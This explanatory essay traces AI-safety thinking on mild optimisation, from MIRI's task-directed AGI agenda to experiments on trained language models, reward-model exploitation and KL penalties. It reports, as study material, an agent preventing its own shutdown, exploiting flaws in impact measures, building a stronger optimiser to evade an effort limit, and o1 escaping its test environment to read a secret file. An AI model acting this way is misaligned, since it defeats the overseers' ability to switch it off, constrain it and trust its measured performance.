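Bostrom called a machine that pursues long-term goals on its own a "sovereign", and one that carries out orders a "genie". Yudkowsky called the second kind a task-directed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wrote about it on Arbital, his online reference site. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) noted that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in supporting technical work on such machines.

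Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why task-directed machines might be easier to make safe. Such a machine can ask its users questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Its designers also have less to specify, since defining what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard but probably easier than describing everything people value. Even so, the entry suggests only that building task-directed machines might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

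One disadvantage of a machine with limited tasks is that the people who give it orders can misuse it for as long as it works, whereas a sovereign's programmers are mainly tempted to misuse it while they are building it. Yudkowsky also advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because they raise more problems, and then to check which of those problems are easier for a machine with limited tasks.

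In the comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano doubted that the benefits of a machine waiting for orders justified involving a person in every important decision. He preferred a machine that predicted what people would ask for and did it. He expected its mistakes to be mostly harmless, since it takes little understanding to predict that people don't want to die. The reply was that such a machine might find a proposal that would kill people but that they would mistakenly approve. A cautious machine could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of machines making burritos.

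In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk, Taylor hoped that task-directed machines could prevent global catastrophes. People could then pursue the larger aim of building more ambitious machines with less time pressure.

### Filling a cauldron

Limited tasks are surprisingly hard to define. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, his talk at Google as MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2017) used the example of filling a cauldron, from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick fetches water until the workshop floods. Soares adapted his talk from one by Yudkowsky, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, which gives the agent a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

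Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Its example is a broomstick filling a cauldron, whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. This goal seems to qualify as a task, since it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline and can't yield more than 1.

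But the broomstick has the same problem as the car-painting AI with a limited utility function. It can never be certain it has succeeded, because its camera or memory might be faulty, so another bucket always raises its expected utility slightly. Its goal is limited in space, time and utility, but doesn't limit how much effort it puts in.

A system that seeks the last fraction of certainty may also act against people's interests. In an example from Taylor's talk for MIRI, a robot that has to put a sandwich in a room has a 99.9% chance of success if it simply makes one. It could raise that chance to 99.9999% by preventing anyone from switching it off first.

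A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron leaves no endless series of better plans to pursue, so it qualifies as a task in Arbital's sense. The broomstick could still expend excess effort by flooding the workshop, which also meets the threshold. It could also have excess impact by destroying the world after 1 pm, when its goal no longer applies. The machine's internal processes need limits too. A routine that tried to make the machine's memory as efficient as possible, for example, would have an unlimited goal of its own.

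### How mildness, low impact and limited tasks fit together

MIRI's researchers proposed to close the two gaps separately. Mild optimisation would limit the resources a system put into its decisions, and an impact measure would limit how much it changed the world. Each of these protections has weaknesses that the others might cover. Suppose the broomstick has four plans:

| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Effort | Measured impact |
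|---|---|---|---|
| Carry water until the cauldron looks full | 0.99 | 10 | 2 |
| Carry water all day | 0.9999 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Divert the river through the workshop with one spell | 0.999 | 1 | 500 |
| Fill the cauldron and lock Mickey out | 0.99 | 12 | 1 |

The last plan has the lowest measured impact because nobody can use the water.

A broomstick that has a limited task but maximises its chance of success carries water all day. If it accepts any plan with a chance of success of at least 0.95 and an effort of at most 20, it can't carry water all day, but it may divert the river, which takes almost no effort. MIRI (2016) acknowledged in its first announcement of the agenda, *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*, that large efforts and large impacts only roughly go together.

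If the broomstick instead chooses the plan with the lowest measured impact among those with at least a 0.95 chance of filling the cauldron, it locks Mickey out, because it is now a hard maximiser of low impact and exploits a flaw in the measure. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give a similar example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). An AI builds a house for someone, then keeps them out of it so that having a home doesn't change their life.

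If the broomstick accepts any plan with a chance of success of at least 0.95, an effort of at most 20 and an impact of at most 5, two plans remain. It can carry water until the cauldron looks full, or fill the cauldron and lock Mickey out. The combined rule still permits the bad plan of locking Mickey out, but no longer gives the broomstick a reason to prefer it. If only a few of the plans that pass all three tests exploit flaws in the impact measure, an agent that stops at an adequate plan is less likely to choose one of them than an agent that minimises impact.

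This works only if the goal itself is limited. If the broomstick's goal were to fill as many cauldrons as possible, no number would be enough, and each extra cauldron would add to the broomstick's impact. The designers would have to decide how many cauldrons were enough, which would turn the goal into a task.

MIRI presented mildness mainly as a safeguard in case the impact measure was flawed or incomplete. Yudkowsky recommended trying to make each protection safe on its own, then assuming it had a flaw and designing the others to compensate.

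### The Other-izer problem

These examples treat effort as a number that is easy to measure and cap. Yudkowsky considered mild optimisation part of a more general "Other-izer problem", the problem of finding a decision rule other than maximising or satisficing. The rule must be reflectively stable and must work for agents with too little computing power to compare every option. For mild optimisation, it also needs a setting for how hard the agent tries, which the agent must have no reason to change.

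Yudkowsky thought the key difficulty was stopping a mild agent from building a hard maximiser. Suppose the broomstick may use at most 20 units of effort. It uses 5 units to enchant a second broomstick that maximises the chance of a full cauldron, and the second one uses a million units. If the rule counts only the first broomstick's effort, the first broomstick has stayed within the limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that a sufficiently advanced human might also build an AI out of laziness, because that was easier than doing the work.

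The obvious correction is to count the effort of everything the agent builds, but it is hard to say what belongs in the total. A rule against building any optimiser would forbid even a thermostat, which is a very weak optimiser because it pushes a room towards a chosen temperature. Allowing weak optimisers would require a way to measure optimisation. Yudkowsky thought it might be acceptable for a mild agent to build another mild agent. He also wanted the total to include any optimisers that an agent deliberately created in the world or inside its own software, even if creating them took little effort.

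For these reasons he expected theory to come before experiment. The machine learning systems of the time did not build better optimisers, and he doubted that a toy problem could represent the danger faithfully. He thought progress would mostly come from "unbounded analysis", the mathematical study of agents with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI.

Taylor and colleagues had another reason to be cautious about evidence from existing systems. Many of those systems were mild only because they lacked the resources and ability to be anything else, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how more capable systems would behave. The agenda ruled out any method that relied on a system not thinking of a particular strategy as a long-term solution.

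### The 2016 agenda

Taylor led the work. MIRI assigned Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team at the time, to work on it for most of the next year or more. In the talk for MIRI, Taylor listed three assumptions behind the agenda: that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning systems, that it might arrive within a couple of decades, and that task-directed machines were a good idea. Taylor was not confident that all three were true but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention.

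A month before the agenda appeared, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems people could study in existing systems. The table lists MIRI's eight topics and the closest match MIRI found for each in that paper.

| MIRI's topic | Question | Closest topic in *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data leave a case unclear, and ask about it? | Robustness to distributional change |
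| Robust human imitation | How can a system imitate people doing difficult tasks? | None |
| Informed oversight | How can a system help people judge its actions? | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system aim at a real sandwich and not at a picture of one held up to its camera? | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | How can a system make an ordinary burrito and not a tiny one that technically counts? | None |
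| Impact measures | How can a system avoid unnecessary side effects? | Avoiding negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has achieved its goal well enough? | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can a system have no incentive to deceive people or compete for resources? | None |

The fifth topic in *Concrete Problems*, how a system can explore safely while it is still learning, has no match on MIRI's list.

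The two groups had much in common. Christiano co-authored *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues, who thanked him for many of the ideas in their own agenda, described their approach as broader and more attentive to little-studied problems. Both groups considered penalising impact to limit side effects. *Concrete Problems* discussed penalising an agent for its "empowerment", a measure of its potential influence over its surroundings, but acknowledged that this had serious drawbacks.

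*Concrete Problems* comes closest to mild optimisation when it suggests capping an agent's reward, as one of several defences against reward hacking. A cap removes the incentive to seek an extreme score. But an agent that maximises its expected capped reward can still keep working to make reaching the cap more likely, as the first broomstick did even though its utility could not exceed 1.

Taylor and colleagues defined mild optimisation as pursuing a goal "without trying too hard". Besides satisficing and quantilizers, they counted three existing techniques as related or partial examples:

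- Regularisation adds a penalty during training so that a model does not fit its training data too closely. Researchers had also used it to learn less extreme policies, which are more likely to work in new situations.
- Early stopping ends training before the model fits the training data as closely as it could. It often performs better on new data as a result.
- Game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search, because a chess program at full strength is no fun to play. They find this easier than specifying the real goal, which is to challenge the player, but not too much.

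Extending regularisation to mild optimisation would require a way to measure how hard a system is optimising. Taylor and colleagues mentioned empowerment and Legg and Hutter's intelligence score as possible starting points, but knew of nobody who had used either to penalise excessive optimisation.

MIRI researchers suggested looking for a penalty on high intelligence that would lead a system to reach its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than simply make it act less intelligently. A less intelligent system is not necessarily more restrained. For example, an enchanted broomstick that spills half the water it is fetching is less intelligent than a careful one, but more likely to flood the workshop.

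Another proposal was to build games like the old Atari ones, with glitches that only a clever sequence of moves could exploit. Researchers could compare ways of training a system to score well without using the glitches, and look for methods likely to work elsewhere. This was the most practical proposal for studying mildness, and researchers could have started on it with the systems of 2016. But a player in an Atari game can't build another player, so the test would leave out the difficulty Yudkowsky considered central.

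MIRI's researchers also wanted to extend quantilizers to cases where a base distribution is hard to specify. Finally, they hoped work on instrumental incentives would produce systems that did not try to modify themselves or pass their computation to other machines. Designers could then adjust a system's abilities until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more abilities.

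### What became of the agenda

The agenda lost most of its staff within about a year. MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and added in *2017 in review* (2018) that the researchers working on the agenda had moved on to other projects on good terms. MIRI had also reduced its focus on the agenda because it found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research, although it still considered the problems highly important.

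There had been earlier signs of slow progress. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, Soares rated progress in its research areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI classed most of the agenda under error tolerance and value specification. For 2016, error tolerance scored 1 and value specification scored 2, although Soares had predicted 3 for each. He expected only 1 for each in 2017. The scores are a rough guide to the agenda's progress, because both categories also covered older research and the agenda had begun partway through 2016.

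MIRI later reorganised its categories and put most of the agenda under "robust delegation", which is about trusting another agent, such as an AI, to carry out a task. MIRI gave this category a 4 for 2017. The results it listed include progress on the "tiling problem", the problem of how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart failures. The first bears on reflective stability, and the second helps explain why hard optimisation goes wrong, but none of the listed results is a method of mild optimisation.

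The published record may be incomplete, because MIRI began keeping many of its results private in early 2017. Outside MIRI, the clearest continuation of the work on mild optimization is the quantilizer research that Kosoy published in 2018 and Carey in 2019. Carey had joined MIRI's machine learning team in 2016, according to a newsletter reposted by the Future of Life Institute.

MIRI kept the aim of building task-directed machines after it turned away from the agenda. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (December 2017) still described them as the most likely way to end the period of greatest danger, and recommended giving them only the abilities needed for that. It placed more weight on understanding how a system works, so that developers should be able to explain how the system uses its computation and which problem each part is solving. This understanding could reveal an internal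 process with an unlimited goal, which a limit on the system's overall choices might miss.

The term "mild optimization" stayed in use on LessWrong, where plex and TurnTrout (2020) defined it as an approach to reducing the effects of Goodhart's law. MIRI moved towards engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and later made policy and communications its main focus. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that, as part of this later change, MIRI closed the Agent Foundations team, which had continued its older theoretical work.

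## How deep learning changed what was being modelled

Satisficers, quantilizers and the mild agents in MIRI's agenda all follow rules that a programmer would write. Developers of modern AI systems instead train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody puts a utility function or an argmax into it. Writers on AI risk had mostly asked what a maximiser would do and how to make it milder. From the late 2010s, more of them asked whether a trained network maximises anything, and by 2025 researchers were running experiments to find out.

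### What training produces

During training, the network produces an output and a formula scores it. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. A language model repeats this process many times as it learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers usually adjust it further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

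Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces is a policy, which may or may not be an optimiser itself.

The umbrella problem shows the difference. Suppose a very simple policy has one weight, θ, and takes the umbrella with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). It starts with θ at 0, so p is one half. The chance of rain is 0.6, and the rewards are 5 for carrying the umbrella, 10 for staying dry without it and 0 for getting wet. REINFORCE, a standard training method, changes θ after each day by

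- step size × reward × (1 − p), if the policy took the umbrella
- −step size × reward × p, if it did not

With a step size of 0.1, taking the umbrella on the first day raises θ by 0.25. Leaving it at home lowers θ by 0.5 if the day is dry and has no effect if it rains. The average change is ½ × 0.25 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.025, so θ tends to rise. If the steps are small enough, the policy will almost certainly end up taking the umbrella nearly every day.

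Argmax would make the same choice, but the trained policy contains only one number, θ. It has no utilities or estimate of the chance of rain, and it does not compare options. If the chance of rain fell to 10%, a maximiser given this estimate would leave the umbrella at home, because leaving it would be worth 9 on average and taking it would be worth 5. The policy would keep taking the umbrella until further training changed θ. A larger network that received a weather forecast might learn to compare expected rewards or might learn a rule of thumb. Its developers could not tell which from the training method alone.

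### Services in place of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of advanced AI had borrowed their central idea, the rational agent with a utility function, from an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler started from what developers do, which is build systems that perform tasks such as translation. Developing new AI systems is also a task. As AI automated more of it, progress could accelerate until AI services covered almost everything people wanted done. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Agents would be one kind of product, and progress would not depend on a powerful agent that rewrote itself.

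In Drexler's account, even very capable services need not together form a hard maximiser. A system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function of its own, just as a company board can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Drexler also used the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence is limited. By that thesis, a very intelligent system could have the goal of translating one page by noon on a fixed computing budget, which would give it little reason to acquire resources.

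Drexler did not claim that services would be safe. They could help people build dangerous agents or empower bad actors, and he thought the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study. Later developments fit the proposal only partly. Companies have automated many separate tasks, but they often use one general model to translate, write code and carry out long projects. Dividing the work into services doesn't show what happens inside such a model.

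### Optimisers inside a network

Also in 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors asked when a trained network would itself be an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called a learned optimiser a "mesa-optimiser" to distinguish it from the training process that produced it.

For example, two programs might both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by storing a good move for every position and the other by searching through possible continuations. Only the second is an optimiser in this sense, even though both could make identical moves. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a network of limited size might do better by learning to search. Hubinger and his co-authors expected varied tasks and limited model size to favour learned search in general.

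A network that searches may search for something other than what its developers rewarded. If the dirt in every training room lies beneath a window, a robot vacuum that searches for routes to windows will score as well as one that searches for dirt, and the difference will appear only in a room where the dirt lies elsewhere. The network might also compare just a few options before acting. A trained system is therefore a hard maximiser of its training objective only if it learns to search, adopts exactly that objective and considers every option.

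The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so he did not think such a function could show how goal-directed a system was. He treated goals as something a system learns, and agency as a matter of degree that depends on traits such as self-awareness, planning, coherence, flexibility, choosing actions for their outcomes and concern with large-scale outcomes.

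A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. For example, a chess engine plans many moves ahead but considers only outcomes on the board. Ngo thought instrumental convergence applied mainly to systems with large-scale goals. He still considered such systems plausible, because people would want AI to do jobs like running a company. Learning those jobs by trial and error would take too long, so a system would have to generalise from shorter tasks, and its goals might generalise in ways nobody intended.

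### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning textbooks are mistaken when they describe agents as maximising reward. That description had made reinforcement learning look like the clearest case of training a maximiser, and Turner admitted believing it while completing a PhD on the subject. Turner defined a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

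Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later discover that the button controls its training. But if thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes, training has not strengthened any tendency to act on such thoughts.

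One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it above all else.

Another objection is that some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. The proofs require the agent to explore very thoroughly. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button itself at each step, and training lasts 10,000 steps, there is a 99% chance that it never presses the button, in which case training never reinforces button-pressing. Turner added that a real robot that tried every possible action would quickly destroy itself.

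A robot that understood the button might even avoid it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, and less rubbish would then reach the bin. Turner used goal preservation, one of the drives Omohundro had expected of a maximiser, to explain why an agent would not take over its own reward. Ring and Orseau had predicted the opposite for agents that maximise reward by definition. Turner agreed with them about AIXI but denied that real training produces anything close to it.

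If Turner is right, designers gain little by looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise, since the trained system won't maximise it, and they should instead ask which ways of thinking the reward will reinforce. His argument doesn't settle how strongly the system will pursue the goals it learns. A robot whose goal is to put rubbish in bins, rather than to get reward, might still empty the bins so that it can fill them again.

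In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, searches before each move for continuations with a good predicted result. An agent that compares plans by their predicted reward is much closer to the older picture. The original essay also left out the later standard practice of applying reinforcement learning to a language model already trained on text.

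### Language models as simulators

In September 2022 a writer using the name Janus published *Simulators*, an essay about models trained only to predict text. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If a computer repeatedly picks a word and adds it to the text, the result may be a conversation between several characters. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that happen under those laws. The same model can produce a ruthless planner and a character with no plans at all, so a character's goals are not the model's goals.

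The way these models learn supports part of this view. The training text is fixed, so the prediction for one word can't make later words easier to predict. Training therefore does not reward the model for steering the text towards a particular ending. A hard maximiser of predictive accuracy might steer the text this way, for instance by producing the same word forever.

Janus thought the characters could still be harmful, since a good enough predictor could simulate an agent with any goal. Reinforcement learning also complicates this view, because it makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear almost every time. That character's plans could work in the real world even if the character is simulated.

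### Whether hard tasks require search

In conversations with Ngo that MIRI published in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of a task matters more than how developers built the system that performs it. Very few plans solve a very hard problem. If one plan in a billion works, and a system finds a working plan nine times out of ten, some process has made success 900 million times more likely than with a random plan. Yudkowsky thought a process this powerful would be dangerous even if the system only proposed plans for people to carry out, because plans that work have to overcome obstacles, including people who might interfere.

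*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 LessWrong essay published under the name Veedrac, makes the argument with a language model that has no goals. A user asks the model how to get a lot of paperclips, and it outputs a program that repeatedly queries the model for the next step and carries out the suggestions. The program behaves like an agent that seeks paperclips because such a program is an effective answer to the question.

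In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares applied similar reasoning to modern training. They described AI systems as grown, because engineers design the training process but not what it produces. They expected training on hard problems to reinforce persistence and resourcefulness, since these help with almost any problem. One of their examples is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model. The server that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the server itself and had it print the secret file.

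Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Turner that a trained system won't necessarily pursue the reward it was trained on, but they are more pessimistic, concluding that developers can't predict what it will pursue instead.

Ngo doubted that the argument was strong enough to rule out safer systems. He thought AI might do valuable research before it had strong, large-scale goals, and asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared the theory to the physical laws that rule out perpetual motion machines. People who know those laws can reject a design without finding its particular flaw.

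A program that stores the best noughts-and-crosses move for every position in a table can play perfectly without searching, because someone did the searching while preparing the table. A network might similarly solve problems without searching, by drawing on solutions that training has already selected or that people have already written down. This explanation becomes less plausible as the problems become less like anything in the training data.

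However, even a very hard problem doesn't require argmax. A system that needs a plan with a 95% chance of success may have to search through billions of plans, but it can stop once it finds one. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect strong search on hard tasks, but much less reason to expect a system to keep searching for a slightly better plan after finding one that works.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

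Experiments can test whether a model's choices are consistent without showing what happens inside it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to measure how often a model chose each one.

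They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility, μₓ, and a variance, σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means one set of numbers can account for choices across many pairs.

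The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if each comparison were a coin toss. Expected utility theory also requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its outcomes, and more capable models came closer to meeting this requirement.

Some of the models' preferences resembled the drives Omohundro had predicted. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues noted that this does not show that present models resist such changes. The evidence on power was mixed. Most models' utilities, regardless of model size, correlated moderately with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI, but more capable models tended to reject coercive power.

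A model can have consistent preferences without being a maximiser. To test whether models maximise, Mazeika and colleagues asked them open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with utilities measured separately. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. A hard maximiser would do so every time, though errors in the measured utilities could lower the score. The models were also only answering questions about imaginary situations.

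The test also forces a choice between "A" and "B". A model can't answer that it has no preference, so the test can't directly record a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The researchers treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model may answer decisively because the prompt requires an answer.

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. A critic who reran part of the experiment found that such results depended heavily on the wording. The original question might ask whether the model preferred saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from a terminal illness. When the critic added to each option that the people in the other group would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities.

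The critic suspected that the models were comparing two pieces of news and did not assume they were choosing who would live. The first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match, and that other changes of wording had made little difference. He also acknowledged that the models have no single utility function. The models' exchange rates between lives moved much closer to one when they could reason before answering.

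### Preferences and effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences measured this way affect how well a model works. They first repeated the forced-choice experiment on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

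The table shows the results of this experiment and three other comparisons, excluding ties. A figure of 50% means the change made no difference.

| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
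| A harmful outcome in place of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility did not help either. Even a prompt offering the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than one with nothing at stake.

A hard maximiser that valued both the preferred and dispreferred outcomes more than losing the competition, and had no reason to save effort, would write the best essay it could in either case, so comparing the two cases would not be enough to rule one out. But the instruction to make an effort improved the essays, so the models had not already been doing their best. A hard maximiser of the measured utilities would have used that spare ability whenever winning would bring about something it valued. The results therefore count strongly against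 treating these utilities as goals that the models maximise, at least if the models took the promised outcomes seriously.

The models may have been able to tell that the competition was fake, as one reader suggested in the discussion of Ackerman's *Do LLMs have desires*, a summary of the same research. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the quality of the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a good reply, but the harmful outcomes included things like biological weapons, which models learn to refuse to help with in any context, real or fictional.

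Zhou and Ackerman also cite experiments by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A preference may therefore influence which option a model recommends without making it work harder to bring that option about. Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the newest and most expensive models, which might behave differently.

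### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how often AI errors fit this description. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

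The town that divides 100 units of water between crops and households can illustrate the measure. The best division gives 50 units to the crops. The table compares the errors of three machines, measured as the squared distance from 50.

| Water the machine gives to crops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Average value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 100, equally often | 0 | 2,500 | 1 | 0 |
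| 40 or 60, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 | 2,400 |

The first machine behaves like a hard maximiser with a faulty objective. The second has no consistent aim but does as much damage as the first. The third has the same error-incoherence as the second but gives the town 96% of the best possible value.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and, in programming, with the number of actions it took. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

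Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models, or slightly less so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

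They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in their tests, but they pointed out that a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence is a poor measure of whether a system pursues goals. A system that makes almost no errors could score very high on it if those few errors were random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the results on model size were mixed at best and tended to go against what the paper emphasised.

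A member of the research team accepted part of this criticism in the comments, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper replaces the unqualified term "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

The link with longer reasoning has other explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a longer argument can make more of the available answers seem plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the pattern but argues that at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, contribute to it.

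Hägele and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each step depends on the state left by the one before, and almost no dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replied that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds ones that do. Companies are now training models to complete longer and longer tasks, and a commenter on the same post argued that models can only succeed at these by staying coherent over time.

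Another commenter distinguished two meanings of coherence, which helps explain the disagreement. A system can get better at combining many actions to complete a task even if its various activities still don't fit together as well as they could. Google can do far more today than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less unified. Yudkowsky's argument about hard tasks requires only the first kind of coherence, whereas a hard maximiser would need both.

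The tasks in the experiments mostly had clear correct answers, so the results don't cover cases where developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues treat a badly specified training objective as a separate source of bias. They worry that this bias will come to dominate as models become more capable and make fewer errors of other kinds.

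## Limits on optimisation in the training of language models

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning have to decide how hard to optimise it for reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, a proxy that predicts how people would rate an answer. A little optimisation against it usually improves the answers, but too much produces poor text that still scores well. In this setting, engineers could measure what happens as a system optimises harder.

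### A penalty for moving away

Many developers limit the optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty at OpenAI. They had the language model GPT-2 continue passages of fiction in four ways, and asked people to choose the best. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to look for a policy π that maximises

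E[r(x, y)] − β × D_KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward model's score and ρ is the reference model. The number β sets the price of each nat of KL divergence. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Boltzmann agent follows the same rule, except that it starts from equal probabilities instead of the reference model's.

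Suppose a reference model summarises an article in one of three ways. It usually writes a plain summary, which is worth 1 to the reader and gets a score of 1 from the reward model. It sometimes writes a good summary, which is worth 2 and scores 2. One time in a hundred, it writes something worthless that scores 4 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The table shows the best policy for different values of β.

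| β | Plain | Good | Worthless | KL divergence | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.30 | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.21 | 3.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 4.51 | 3.98 | 0.02 |

With β at 1, the summaries get slightly better. With β at 0.5, the average score is more than double what it was without training, but the summaries are worse. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches argmax, always choosing the summary with the highest score.

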